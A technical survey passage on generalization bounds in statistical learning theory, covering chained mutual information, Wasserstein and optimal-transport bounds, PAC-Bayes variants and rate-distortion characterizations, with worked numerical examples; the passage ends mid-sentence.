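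The largest gap is the length of $G$, whose mean is $\sqrt{\pi/2}\approx1.25$. A random direction has an expected gap of zero, so the algorithm's expected gap is $1.25\,\varepsilon$, or 0.063 for $\varepsilon=1/20$. The ordinary information bound is infinite, because $W$ equals the direction of $G$ with probability $1/20$, whereas the two would never be equal if they were independent. Chaining over the whole class gives a bound of 19.04 for every $\varepsilon$, because it doesn't depend on the algorithm.

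For the chained information bound, cut the circle into $m=2^{k+2}$ equal arcs at level $k$, starting with two half-circles at $k=-1$. With $p=\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)/m$, the probability that $W$ falls in the same arc as the direction of $G$, the information is

$$I([W]_k;G)=p\ln(mp)+(1-p)\ln(1-\varepsilon) .$$

For two half-circles and $\varepsilon=1/20$, the information is only 0.00125 nats, which contributes 0.30 to the bound. With 256 arcs, the information is over 70 times larger but contributes only 0.02 because the links are short. The full bound is 1.10. At $\varepsilon=1/400$ it falls to 0.061, which follows the effect of the noise well but is still nearly 20 times the true value of 0.0031.

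With a single observation, the individual-sample bound is the same as the ordinary one, so it is also infinite. Bu and colleagues study the same problem with $n$ observations, where the algorithm uses the direction of their average. In that setting, the individual-sample bound is much closer to the expected gap than the chained bound is. For large $n$, $I(W;z_i)$ is about $\varepsilon^2\pi/(4n)$, and the bound is about $\varepsilon\sqrt{\pi/(2n)}$, which equals the expected gap. So neither refinement is always better.

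### Small subsets and unbounded spaces

An algorithm may have access to a huge class but nearly always choose from a small part of it. For linear models, for example, stochastic gradient descent tends to find solutions of small norm. Suppose that the class splits into $A$ and $B$, and that $W$ falls in $A$ with probability $\alpha$. If $N_A$ and $N_B$ are the covering numbers of the two parts, and $H(\alpha)\le\ln2$ is the entropy of the choice between them, Asadi and colleagues obtain

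$$\mathbb{E}X_W\le\frac6{\sqrt n}\sum_{k>k_0}2^{-k}\sqrt{\alpha\ln N_A(2^{-k})+(1-\alpha)\ln N_B(2^{-k})+H(\alpha)} .$$

The proof combines separate covers of the two parts and bounds the information at each level by the entropy of the rounded output. Suppose that at some scale the metric entropy is 10 for $A$ and 1,000 for $B$. With $\alpha=0.99$, the square root in the sum is 4.5, whereas covering $B$ alone contributes 31.6 to Dudley's sum. Using the theorem requires a lower bound on $\alpha$, and $\alpha$ depends on the unknown data distribution.

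Partitions of this kind also require a bounded class. Zhou, Tian and Liu (2022), in *Stochastic Chaining and Strengthened Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds*, replace rounding with random noise. Their chain consists of random versions $W_k$ of the output that become noisier as $k$ decreases, and $W_{k-1}$ depends on the data only through $W_k$. The expected gap must be zero at the noisy end of the chain and approach that of $W$ at the other end. Then

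$$\mathbb{E}X_W\le\frac1{\sqrt n}\sum_k\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\rho(W_k,W_{k-1})^2}\;\sqrt{2\,I(W_k;S)} .$$

Here $\rho$ is any distance for which the differences between gaps are sub-Gaussian with scale $\rho/\sqrt n$. The average squared length of a link replaces the radius of a cell, so the class no longer has to be bounded. Ordinary nested partitions are a special case.

For the average of Gaussian data, Zhou and colleagues add Gaussian noise whose variance halves at each level. The information at level $k$ is at most $\frac12\ln(1+2^k)$, and the chained bound, summed over all positive and negative levels, is below $13\sigma^2/n$, which has the same order as the true gap. With $\sigma=1$ and 10,000 examples, it is 0.0013, about a tenth of the individual-sample bound. The individual-sample bound depends on the variation of the whole loss, while the chained bound depends only on how the gap changes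 as the estimate moves, and the estimate moves by only about $\sigma/\sqrt n$. On the circle, adding uniform noise and adjusting how fast it shrinks lowers the bound at $\varepsilon=1/20$ from 1.10 to 0.50.

Chaining also removes the logarithm for VC classes when no hypothesis is always right. Haghifam and colleagues note that Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues obtained the order $\sqrt{d/n}$ for deterministic algorithms in 2020 by chaining the conditional information. Zhou and colleagues recover the same rate for randomized algorithms, but their proof bounds the information at each level by the logarithm of a covering number, so it is essentially Dudley's argument and doesn't depend on the particular algorithm.

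### Estimating the information

These bounds are hard to evaluate in practice because they depend on how the output varies across training samples from an unknown distribution, and a single training run gives only one output. The dimension of $S$ also grows with the number of examples, which makes $I(W;S)$ very hard to estimate from repeated runs. The chained form also requires finding the probability of every cell at every level.

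Bu and colleagues reply that $I(W;z_i)$ is much easier to estimate, because the dimension of one example doesn't grow with $n$. They trained a logistic regression with two weights on each of 5,000 independent training sets and estimated the information from the distances between nearby results. The estimated bound decreased with sample size much as the actual gap did. However, anyone who can draw 5,000 fresh training sets can measure the gap directly, and estimating information becomes much harder with more weights.

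Clerico and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty but argue that the bounds provide insight into learning and have led to computable bounds for specific algorithms. One such algorithm is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds Gaussian noise to every gradient step. If step $t$ has size $\eta_t$ and noise of standard deviation $\sigma_t$, and no gradient is longer than $L$, the step reveals at most $\eta_t^2L^2/(2\sigma_t^2)$ nats about the example it uses. Adding up the steps gives

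$$|\mathbb{E}X_W|\le\frac12\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_t\frac{\eta_t^2L^2}{\sigma_t^2}},$$

which Pensia, Jog and Loh derived in 2018. Apart from $L$, it contains only settings that the user chooses. With step sizes proportional to $1/t$, noise variance equal to the step size and $K$ passes through the data, the bound is of order $\sqrt{\ln(nK)/n}$. The individual-sample version improves this to about $\sqrt{\ln K/n}$ when every pass uses each example once. In typical use, though, the noise variance is smaller by a factor of about $n$. As Bu and colleagues point out, the bound then doesn't shrink as the sample grows.

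## Wasserstein distance bounds

If an algorithm returns the average of its $n$ training examples, its output has infinite mutual information with the data, but replacing one example moves the output by only $1/n$ of the distance between the old example and the new one. Wasserstein bounds use this kind of movement to bound the expected generalization gap in terms of how far the training data shift the distribution of the output. They require a distance $\rho$ between hypotheses and a loss that changes slowly as the hypothesis moves.

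### Couplings

A coupling of two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is a pair of random points $(X,Y)$, possibly dependent, in which $X$ has distribution $P$ and $Y$ has distribution $Q$. Zhang, Liu and Tao (2018), in *An Optimal Transport View on Generalization*, describe it as a plan for moving one pile of dirt onto the site of another. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance the dirt travels under the best plan:

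$$\mathrm{Wass}(P,Q)=\inf_{(X,Y)}\mathbb{E}\,\rho(X,Y) .$$

Suppose that $P$ always returns 0 and $Q$ always returns 0.001. The only coupling pairs 0 with 0.001, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.001. The relative entropy is infinite whether $Q$ returns 0.001 or 1,000, because $Q$ gives probability zero to the only point that $P$ can return.

### Lipschitz losses

If a function $f$ changes by at most $L$ times the distance between its arguments, then for any coupling

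$$|\mathbb{E}_Pf-\mathbb{E}_Qf|\le\mathbb{E}|f(X)-f(Y)|\le L\,\mathbb{E}\,\rho(X,Y),$$

and the best coupling gives $|\mathbb{E}_Pf-\mathbb{E}_Qf|\le L\,\mathrm{Wass}(P,Q)$. Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality states that this can't be improved for all $f$ at once. The Wasserstein distance is exactly the largest difference in expectation over all 1-Lipschitz functions.

Now let the loss $\ell(w,z)$ be $L$-Lipschitz in the hypothesis $w$ for every example $z$. Let $W$ be the output on the sample $S$, and let $W'$ have the same distribution as $W$ but be independent of $S$. Then $\mathbb{E}L_D(W)=\mathbb{E}L_S(W')$, so the expected gap is $\mathbb{E}[L_S(W')-L_S(W)]$. For a fixed sample, the training loss is an average of $L$-Lipschitz functions and so is $L$-Lipschitz itself. Duality gives

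$$|\mathbb{E}X_W|\le L\,\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{Wass}(P_{W|S},P_W),$$

a bound that Wang and colleagues proved in 2019. The distribution $P_W$ is unknown in practice, but Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues show in their monograph that any distribution chosen without the data can replace it if we double the bound. The factor of two appears because the expected loss $L_D$ now varies with the hypothesis as well.

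Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and colleagues (2021), in *Tighter Expected Generalization Error Bounds via Wasserstein Distance*, apply the argument to one example at a time. The expected gap is the average over $i$ of $\mathbb{E}[\ell(W',z_i)-\ell(W,z_i)]$, and conditioning on $z_i$ alone gives

$$|\mathbb{E}X_W|\le\frac Ln\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{Wass}(P_{W|z_i},P_W) .$$

Zhang and colleagues had already proved this for algorithms that ignore the order of the examples. The single-sample bound is never larger than the full-dataset bound, because $P_{W|z_i}$ is an average of the distributions $P_{W|S}$ over the other examples, and averaging can cancel some of their differences from $P_W$.

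For algorithms that depend on the order of the samples, *Tighter Expected Generalization Error Bounds via Convexity of Information Measures* (2022) tightens the bound by averaging the conditional distributions over $i$ before measuring the distance to $P_W$. Suppose that $z_1$ and $z_2$ are fair $\pm1$ coin flips and that the output is $z_1-z_2$. Conditioning on $z_1=1$ raises the mean of the output by 1, and conditioning on $z_2=1$ lowers it by 1, so the single-sample bound is $L$. The average of these two conditional distributions is exactly $P_W$, so the improved bound is zero.

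Since the Wasserstein distance is an infimum, any coupling gives an upper bound on it. One natural coupling trains the algorithm twice with the same internal randomness, once on $S$ and once with a fresh example in place of $z_i$. If $W^{(i)}$ is the second output, then

$$|\mathbb{E}X_W|\le\frac Ln\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}\,\rho(W,W^{(i)}) .$$

The expected gap is therefore at most $L$ times the average distance the output moves when one example changes. This is a form of algorithmic stability, averaged over samples.

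### Ignoring the geometry

The discrete metric puts any two different hypotheses at distance 1. The cost of a coupling is then the probability that $X\ne Y$, and the least possible cost is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to the same event. Any loss between 0 and 1 is 1-Lipschitz in this metric. Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation by $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)/2}$, so the single-sample bound implies

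$$|\mathbb{E}X_W|\le\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{TV}(P_{W|z_i},P_W)\le\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sqrt{\frac{I(W;z_i)}2}\le\sqrt{\frac{I(W;S)}{2n}} .$$

The last two expressions are the individual-sample and ordinary mutual information bounds. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues also use the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, $\mathrm{TV}\le\sqrt{1-e^{-\mathrm{KL}}}$, which is tighter than Pinsker's when the relative entropy exceeds about 1.6 nats. This inequality keeps the bound at or below 1 even when an example has infinite mutual information with the output.

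The same steps applied to the full-dataset bound give only $\sqrt{I(W;S)/2}$, without the factor $1/\sqrt n$. For 10 bits of information and 10,000 examples, this is 1.86, which is vacuous, while the mutual information bound is 0.019. The mutual information bound has the extra factor because, for a fixed hypothesis, an average over $n$ independent examples fluctuates by only about $1/\sqrt n$. The transport argument instead fixes the sample and uses only the Lipschitz constant of the training loss, which generally stays at $L$ when $n$ functions with constant $L$ are averaged. The single-sample bound depends on $n$ through the small influence of each example.

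### The mean of a Gaussian sample

Let the data be $d$-dimensional Gaussian vectors with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ in each coordinate. The algorithm returns their average, and the loss is the Euclidean distance $\|w-z\|$, which is 1-Lipschitz in $w$. The difference between the output and a new example has variance $\sigma^2(1+1/n)$ per coordinate, but for a training example the variance is $\sigma^2(1-1/n)$. The expected gap is therefore

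$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac2n}\,\big(\sqrt{n+1}-\sqrt{n-1}\big)\frac{\Gamma(\frac{d+1}2)}{\Gamma(\frac d2)}\approx\frac{\sigma\sqrt d}n .$$

Conditioning on one example moves the centre of the output's distribution by $\|z_i-\mu\|/n$, which is about $\sigma\sqrt d/n$, and narrows the distribution very slightly. The single-sample Wasserstein bound is therefore almost equal to the gap. Conditioning on the whole sample fixes the output, so the Wasserstein distance is the typical distance between two independent outputs, which is of order $\sigma\sqrt{d/n}$. With $\sigma=1$ and 10,000 examples, the values are as follows.

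| Quantity | Order | $d=1$ | $d=250$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gap | $\sigma\sqrt d/n$ | 0.00008 | 0.0016 |
| Single-sample Wasserstein | $\sigma\sqrt d/n$ | 0.00008 | 0.0016 |
| Replacing one example | $\sigma\sqrt d/n$ | 0.00011 | 0.0022 |
| Full-dataset Wasserstein | $\sigma\sqrt{d/n}$ | 0.011 | 0.22 |
| Individual-sample information | $\sigma\sqrt{d/n}$ | 0.010 | 0.16 |
| Full mutual information | infinite | infinite | infinite |

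The individual-sample information bound is about a hundred times too large. As with squared loss, it depends on how much the whole loss varies, which is of order $\sigma$, although each coordinate of the output varies by only $\sigma/\sqrt n$.

This mismatch can be corrected without giving up information. By a theorem of Bobkov and Götze, if every 1-Lipschitz function of the hypothesis is sub-Gaussian with scale $s$ under $P_W$, then $\mathrm{Wass}(Q,P_W)\le s\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P_W)}$ for every $Q$. Here $s=\sigma/\sqrt n$ and each example has about $d/(2n)$ nats of mutual information with the output, so the right-hand side is about $\sigma\sqrt d/n$, which is the correct order.

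### Distances between data distributions

One can also reverse the roles and ask how much knowing the output changes the distribution of the data. Lopez and Jog proved a bound of this kind in 2018. If the loss is $L$-Lipschitz in the example for every hypothesis, the single-sample version is

$$|\mathbb{E}X_W|\le\frac Ln\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{Wass}(P_{z_i|W},P_{z_i}) .$$

Mutual information is symmetric in the data and the output, but the Wasserstein distance depends on which one we condition on. In the Gaussian example, conditioning on one data point moves the output by about $\sigma\sqrt d/n$. Conditioning on the output moves the conditional mean of every data point from $\mu$ to $W$, a distance of about $\sigma\sqrt{d/n}$. For $d=250$, the data-distribution bound is 0.16, a hundred times the gap.

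The opposite happens for the noisy choice on a circle, where the algorithm returns the direction of the Gaussian pair $G$ with probability $\varepsilon$ and a random direction otherwise. Given the output $W$, $G$ has its original distribution with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and points along $W$ with probability $\varepsilon$. Rotating $G$ into that direction moves it by 1.6 on average, so the bound is at most $1.6\,\varepsilon$, or 0.080 for $\varepsilon=1/20$. The expected gap is 0.063, and the chained mutual information bound was 1.10. The output-distribution bound doesn't apply because the loss can change arbitrarily fast with $w$ when $G$ is large.

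A different comparison leaves the algorithm out entirely. Let $D_n$ be the empirical distribution, which gives mass $1/n$ to each training example. If every hypothesis has a loss that is $L$-Lipschitz in the example, duality gives

$$\sup_{h\in H}|L_D(h)-L_S(h)|\le L\,\mathrm{Wass}(D,D_n) .$$

*Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) uses a bound of this type for models trained on deliberately perturbed inputs, and *Generalization error bounds for two-layer neural networks with Lipschitz loss function* (2026) takes a similar approach. Such bounds shrink slowly with sample size when the data are high-dimensional. By duality, $\mathrm{Wass}(D,D_n)$ is the largest gap over all 1-Lipschitz functions, so for data spread over $d\ge3$ dimensions it has the same order as before, $n^{-1/d}$. With 20 dimensions and a million examples, $n^{-1/d}$ is still about 0.5.

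*Variational Principles and Machine Learning* (2026) notes that the exponent depends on the intrinsic dimension of the data, not on the number of coordinates. If the same million examples lie on a four-dimensional surface, the value falls from 0.5 to 0.03. For data from a finite set, *Statistical Guarantees for Reasoning Probes on Looped Boolean Circuits* (2026) describes proofs that map the set into Euclidean space. One replaces distances with their square roots and obtains the one-dimensional rate, $n^{-1/2}$.

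### Chaining by way of the gradient

Clerico and colleagues found a general way to turn bounds based on data distributions into chained bounds. Let $\mathcal D$ be any measure of the discrepancy between two distributions. Suppose that for every fixed $w$, replacing the sample distribution $P_S$ by another distribution $Q$ changes the expected training loss by at most $\xi\,\mathcal D(P_S,Q)$. Then the expected gap is at most $\xi\,\mathbb{E}\,\mathcal D(P_S,P_{S|W})$. If instead the directional derivatives of the training loss with respect to $w$ satisfy this condition, the bound becomes

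$$|\mathbb{E}X_W|\le\xi\sum_{k\ge1}\varepsilon_{k-1}\,\mathbb{E}\,\mathcal D(P_S,P_{S|W_k}),$$

where $W_k$ is the output rounded to a net of radius $\varepsilon_k$. The nets are nested, start from a single point and become arbitrarily fine. The theorem assumes that the hypotheses form a closed, bounded, convex set with non-empty interior, and that the loss and its gradient are bounded.

The proof uses the links of an ordinary chain. The difference in loss between $W_k$ and $W_{k-1}$ is the integral of the derivative along the segment joining them. Since the segment is at most $\varepsilon_{k-1}$ long, the link satisfies the original condition with constant $\xi\varepsilon_{k-1}$, so the unchained bound applies to it. Choosing $\mathcal D=\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ recovers the chained mutual information bound.

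For the Wasserstein version, measure the distance between two samples by the square root of the sum of squared distances between corresponding examples. If the gradient of the loss is $\xi$-Lipschitz in the example, then

$$|\mathbb{E}X_W|\le\frac{\xi}{\sqrt n}\sum_{k\ge1}\varepsilon_{k-1}\,\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{Wass}(P_S,P_{S|W_k}) .$$

The factor $1/\sqrt n$ comes from the choice of metric, not from concentration, so the examples don't have to be independent. The bound may not fall at this rate, because the distance between whole samples may grow with $n$.

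In the simplest example, there is a single data point $x$, uniform on $(-\theta,\theta)$. Hypotheses are numbers in $[-1,1]$, the loss is $\frac12(w-x)^2$ and the algorithm returns $w=x$. The expected gap is $\theta^2/3$. After subtracting a term from the loss that doesn't depend on $w$, the unchained Wasserstein bound is $0.67\,\theta$. The chained bound is $2.35\,\theta^2$. For $\theta=1/64$, the gap is 0.00008 and the two bounds are 0.010 and 0.0006. Chaining contributes one factor of $\theta$, because at scales coarser than $\theta$ the rounded output is always 0 and carries no information about $x$. The other factor comes from the Wasserstein distance, since the data vary by only about $\theta$. The chained mutual information bound has only the first factor and is $3.50\,\theta$, or 0.055 for $\theta=1/64$.

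If $\theta$ is known in advance, restricting the hypotheses to $[-\theta,\theta]$ makes the relevant Lipschitz constant $\theta$ and lowers the unchained bound to $0.67\,\theta^2$. The chained bound achieves the same order without this restriction.

Clerico and colleagues also study an example on the circle in which the data point is Gaussian with mean $(a,0)$ and the algorithm returns its direction. As $a$ grows, the output concentrates around one direction and the gap falls like $1/a$. The unchained bound stays of constant order, while the chained bound falls at least as fast as $(\ln a)/a$. Chaining may help less if the output clusters around two distant points, because even the coarsest rounding may show which cluster it fell in, and that may reveal a lot about the data. Each distance in the chained sum is at most the unchained distance, but their weighted sum can still be larger.

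### PAC-Bayes with transport costs

The algorithm-dependent bounds above all concern the average over samples. *Integral Probability Metrics PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Amit et al., 2022) brought the Wasserstein distance into PAC-Bayes, where guarantees hold with high probability. *Learning-to-Optimize with PAC-Bayesian Guarantees* (2024) describes later work by Haddouche and Guedj that connects such bounds to the output of optimization algorithms.

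Beck, Ochs and Fadili (2026), in *Optimal Transport PAC-Bayes Bounds*, allow any transport cost $c(g,h)$ in place of the distance. They assume that the squared gaps satisfy $X_g^2-X_h^2\le K_n\,c(g,h)$ for every two hypotheses. Let $P$ be the prior, $Q$ the learned distribution and $\mathrm{OT}_c(Q,P)$ the least average cost over all couplings. Averaging the assumption over the best coupling gives

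$$\mathbb{E}_QX^2\le\mathbb{E}_PX^2+K_n\,\mathrm{OT}_c(Q,P) .$$

Because $P$ doesn't depend on the data, $\mathbb{E}_PX^2$ is at most $\ln(n/\delta)/(2(n-1))$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ for losses between 0 and 1. Since $(\mathbb{E}_QX)^2\le\mathbb{E}_QX^2$, every $Q$ then satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}X_h\le\sqrt{K_n\,\mathrm{OT}_c(Q,P)+\frac{\ln(n/\delta)}{2(n-1)}} .$$

The prior and $Q$ may both be point masses. For example, the prior could sit at a model's initial weights and $Q$ at its trained weights, and the penalty would then depend on how far training moved them. The transport cost $c$ need not be proportional to the distance $\rho$. With $c=\ln(1+\rho)$, the cost per unit of distance is lower for long moves than for short ones.

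For linear regression, Beck and colleagues prove that a constant of order $1/n$ is enough with high probability, regardless of the number of weights. If weight vectors have length at most 1, and inputs and labels have size at most $1/2$, then with 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$ their bound is 0.025 when $Q$ equals the prior and 0.035 when $Q$ is at Wasserstein distance 1 from it.

The assumption on the squared gaps is strong. Ordinary PAC-Bayes needs no condition on how the gap varies between hypotheses. If $K_n$ doesn't shrink with $n$, the penalty for moving away from the prior doesn't either. A natural way to get $K_n$ of order $1/n$ is to show that both the gap and its rate of change are of order $1/\sqrt n$ throughout the class, which is a form of uniform convergence, so Beck and colleagues use Rademacher complexity and VC dimension to verify the condition in some cases. The bound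 then depends on the size of the class as well as on the distance from the prior.

### Estimating the distance

Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues acknowledge that the Wasserstein distance is difficult to characterize or estimate. For example, suppose we estimate the distance between two distributions over 1,000 weights from 1,000 draws of each. If both are the same standard Gaussian, the true distance is zero. But two independent draws are typically about 45 apart, and even the best matching between the two sets leaves an average distance of more than 40.

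Some recent methods make parts of the problem easier. Figueiredo, Adams and Laurenti (2026), in *Efficient Distribution Learning with Error Bounds in Wasserstein Distance*, approximate an unknown distribution by a discrete one and compute a high-confidence bound on the distance between them. The size of their optimization problem depends only on the number of points in the approximation. *Variational Principles and Machine Learning* reduces its estimates to distributions on the real line, where sorting gives the exact distance between samples. But each draw from an output distribution still requires a complete training run on a fresh sample.

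The coupling that replaces one example avoids most of this. It requires only the average of the scalar $\rho(W,W^{(i)})$, which a modest number of paired training runs may be enough to estimate. But, as with estimates of information, anyone who has the fresh examples can measure the gap directly. The transport bound is more useful when a proof limits the movement in advance, as in the Gaussian example.

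### Finding a Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant $L$ is often a bigger obstacle. The 0/1 loss of a threshold classifier has no finite Lipschitz constant in the usual distance on the line, because two thresholds can be arbitrarily close and still have losses that differ by 1. The discrete metric avoids this problem but treats all distinct thresholds as equally far apart. The logistic and hinge losses are Lipschitz in the prediction, so for linear models with bounded inputs they are also Lipschitz in the weights.

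In neural networks, a change to one layer's weights passes through all the later layers, which may amplify it. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025) observes that known upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant in weight space are usually very loose. Distance between weights can also overstate the difference between the functions they define. For example, $v\max(0,ux)$ is the same function for $(u,v)=(1,1)$ and $(100,0.01)$, but these weights are about 99 apart.

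One remedy is to use coordinates that don't change under such rescaling. These coordinates merge equivalent weights, which can never increase relative entropy, so a PAC-Bayes bound based on relative entropy can't get worse. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* finds that the new coordinates can reduce the growth of the Lipschitz constant with depth, but may increase the Wasserstein distance between the prior and the learned distribution.

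*Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) gives two bounds that compare the distributions of training and test data inside a network. The relative-entropy bound never increases from one layer to the next, but it is infinite if the distributions don't overlap. The Wasserstein bound remains finite in that case, but it may be smallest at any layer.

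## How far chaining, information and transport bounds agree

The bounds in the last few sections can differ by a factor of a hundred or more on the same learning problem, but their proofs all compare the learned hypothesis with one that doesn't depend on the data, whose expected generalization gap is zero, and then bound the difference. This suggests that the bounds may be versions of one result.

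### One inequality behind the upper bounds

Chu and Raginsky (2023), in *A Unified Framework for Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds*, derive many of the known upper bounds from a single inequality, the decorrelation lemma. Let $P$ and $Q$ be distributions on the same space, let $L$ be the ratio of their densities, and let $f$ and $g$ be non-negative functions. In the sub-Gaussian case, the lemma states that

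$$\mathbb{E}_P[fg]\le\sqrt2\;\mathbb{E}_P\Big[f\sqrt{\ln(1+L)}\Big]+\mathbb{E}_Q\Big[f\,\big(e^{g^2}-1\big)\Big].$$

The proof uses the inequality $xy\le\sqrt2\,x\sqrt{\ln(1+x)}+e^{y^2}-1$ for $x,y\ge0$. If $y\le\sqrt{2\ln(1+x)}$, the first term on the right is at least $xy$. Otherwise $e^{y^2/2}-1>x$, and multiplying this by $e^{y^2/2}+1>y$ gives $e^{y^2}-1>xy$. Setting $x=L$ and $y=g$, multiplying by $f$ and averaging under $Q$ gives the lemma.

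In a generalization bound, $P$ is the distribution of the output $W$ given the sample $S$, and $Q$ is a distribution fixed without the data. The function $g$ is the size of the gap divided by $\sqrt6$ times its sub-Gaussian scale, and $f$ is that divisor. Under $Q$ the hypothesis is independent of the sample, so $e^{g^2}-1$ averages at most 1. All the dependence on the data is in the density ratio $L$, and the average of $\sqrt{\ln(1+L)}$ is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)+1}$. For losses between 0 and 1, choosing the best $Q$ gives

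$$\mathbb{E}|X_W|\le\sqrt{\frac{6\,(I(W;S)+4)}{n}} .$$

This is the mutual information bound with worse constants. For 10 bits of information and 10,000 examples, it is 0.081, about four times the value from the direct argument. The same steps give the conditional information bound if the only randomness is in the coin flips that choose between training and ghost examples, and $Q$ may depend on the pairs but not on the flips.

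The lemma is more flexible than the variational formula behind the earlier information bounds because $f$ can vary from point to point. Chu and Raginsky use this flexibility to account for the distance between hypotheses. They take any coupling of the algorithm's output $W$ with a hypothesis $V$ drawn from $Q$, and apply the lemma to $X_W-X_V$ with $f$ proportional to $\rho(W,V)$. If the algorithm ignores its data, we can take $V=W$, and the bound is zero. Without the coupling, a term of order $1/\sqrt n$ would remain.

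### Different paths, different bounds

The final step is to move from $Q$ to the output's distribution gradually, through random hypotheses $W_0,W_1,\dots,W_K$. The first has distribution $Q$, independently of the sample, and the last is the output. Suppose that differences between gaps have sub-Gaussian scale $\rho/\sqrt n$. For each link, choose a reference distribution that doesn't depend on the sample, let $(\bar W_k,\bar W_{k-1})$ be a pair drawn from it, and let $L_k$ be the density ratio between the actual link given the sample and the reference. Then

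$$\mathbb{E}X_W\le\sqrt{\frac{12}{n}}\,\sum_{k=1}^K\mathbb{E}\Big[\rho(W_k,W_{k-1})\sqrt{\ln(1+L_k)}+\rho(\bar W_k,\bar W_{k-1})\Big].$$

This is chaining, but through probability distributions instead of the centres of nets. Different choices of path and reference give different bounds.

Suppose the $W_k$ are noisier versions of the output for smaller $k$, and the reference is the distribution of the link averaged over samples. The density ratio then measures the information in $W_k$ about the data. This recovers the stochastic chaining bound of Zhou and colleagues, along with the chained mutual information bound, up to constants and an extra term for the length of each link.

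For the Fernique–Talagrand upper bound, let $T$ be a finite index set of diameter 1, let $\nu$ be any probability measure on it, and let $\tau$ be the index at which the process is largest. At level $k$, draw a point from $\nu$ restricted to the ball of radius $2^{-k}$ around $\tau$. The path starts at $\nu$ itself, because the ball of radius 1 is the whole set, and ends at $\tau$. Restricting $\nu$ to a ball multiplies its density there by $1/\nu(B(\tau,2^{-k}))$. If we draw the two ends of a link independently, the link is at most $3\cdot2^{-k}$ long and its density ratio is at most the square of this factor. Each link therefore contributes about $2^{-k}\sqrt{\ln(1/\nu(B(\tau,2^{-k})))}$, and summing over $k$ gives

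$$\mathbb{E}X_\tau\le C\left(\mathrm{diam}(T)+\mathbb{E}\int_0^{\mathrm{diam}(T)}\sqrt{\ln\frac1{\nu(B(\tau,r))}}\,dr\right).$$

Replacing the average over $\tau$ by the worst point gives the Fernique–Talagrand functional. The diameter adds at most a constant factor, because two points at distance $\mathrm{diam}(T)$ have disjoint balls at every radius below $\mathrm{diam}(T)/2$, so at least one of the balls has at most half the mass. The inequality holds for any random index, including the output of a learning algorithm, so an algorithm that mostly returns hypotheses in regions of large mass has a smaller bound than the one given by the worst point in the class.

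A third path moves the output's distribution along the shortest route to $P_W$, its average over samples. Here distance means the Wasserstein distance with squared costs, $\mathrm{Wass}_2$. The resulting bound is of order

$$\frac1{\sqrt n}\left(\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{Wass}_2(P_{W|S},P_W)+\sum_k\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{Wass}_2(\text{step }k)\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}_k}\Big]\right),$$

where $\mathrm{KL}_k$ is the relative entropy between the link given the sample and the link averaged over samples. Unlike the full-dataset Wasserstein bound, it has a factor $1/\sqrt n$, and it doesn't need a Lipschitz loss on every example. But it is infinite for a deterministic algorithm whose output is a continuous random vector. Given the sample, each intermediate hypothesis is $(1-t)w+tV$, where $w$ is the output and $V$ is an independent draw from $P_W$. Two such points at known values of $t$ determine $w$, so every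 link reveals the output exactly, and $\mathrm{KL}_k$ is infinite. Rounding the output, as in chained mutual information, avoids this.

These upper bounds have a common proof, but we need lower bounds to know whether any of them is tight.

### The rate-distortion integral

Liu found a quantity that is both an upper and a lower bound for Gaussian processes. Let $Z$ be a random index with law $\mu$. The rate-distortion function

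$$\mathcal R_\mu(r)=\inf\big\{I(U;Z):\ \mathbb{E}\,\rho(U,Z)^2\le r^2\big\}$$

is the least information that a description $U$ must contain about $Z$ if its root-mean-square error is at most $r$. Let $w(\mu)$ be the largest possible value of $\mathbb{E}X_Z$ when $Z$ may depend on the process in any way but must keep the law $\mu$. In learning terms, the process is the gap and $Z$ is the output, so $w(\mu)$ is the worst expected gap of any algorithm whose outputs follow this law. For a Gaussian process, with $\rho$ equal to the standard deviation of differences,

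$$w(\mu)\asymp\int_0^\infty\sqrt{\mathcal R_\mu(r)}\,dr,$$

where $\asymp$ means equality up to constant factors. For a sub-Gaussian process the integral is still an upper bound.

The simplest example is $X_t=tG$, with $G$ a standard Gaussian variable and $t$ any real number. The supremum over all $t$ is infinite. But if $Z$ must also have a standard Gaussian law, $\mathbb{E}X_Z$ is largest when $Z=G$, which gives $w(\mu)=\mathbb{E}G^2=1$. Describing $Z$ to within $r$ takes $\ln(1/r)$ nats for $r<1$, and the integral of the square root of this quantity from $0$ to $1$ is $\sqrt\pi/2\approx0.89$.

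The integral is never larger than Dudley's, because specifying the nearest centre of a cover takes at most $\ln N(r)$ nats. It differs from Dudley's in the same way that generic chaining does. At any one radius, some law $\mu$, such as the uniform law on a packing, requires information of about the order of the metric entropy. Dudley's integral in effect uses a new law at every radius, whereas this integral uses the same $\mu$ throughout.

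### Lifting to a symmetric set

Liu's proof relies on Fernique's theorem that Dudley's integral gives the expected supremum of a stationary Gaussian process up to a constant factor. Most processes are not stationary, so Liu builds a larger one that is. When $T$ is finite and the probabilities $\mu(t)$ are rational, Liu takes $N$ independent copies of the process and considers all sequences of $N$ indices in which each $t$ appears $N\mu(t)$ times. For example, three indices with probabilities $1/2$, $1/4$ and $1/4$ give 12 such sequences when $N=4$. The value of the larger process at a sequence is the sum of the original process's values at the sequence's indices, one from each copy.

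Any of these sequences can be turned into any other by shuffling its positions, and shuffling preserves distances. The lifted process is therefore stationary, however uneven $T$ was. As $N$ grows, two limits connect it with the original:

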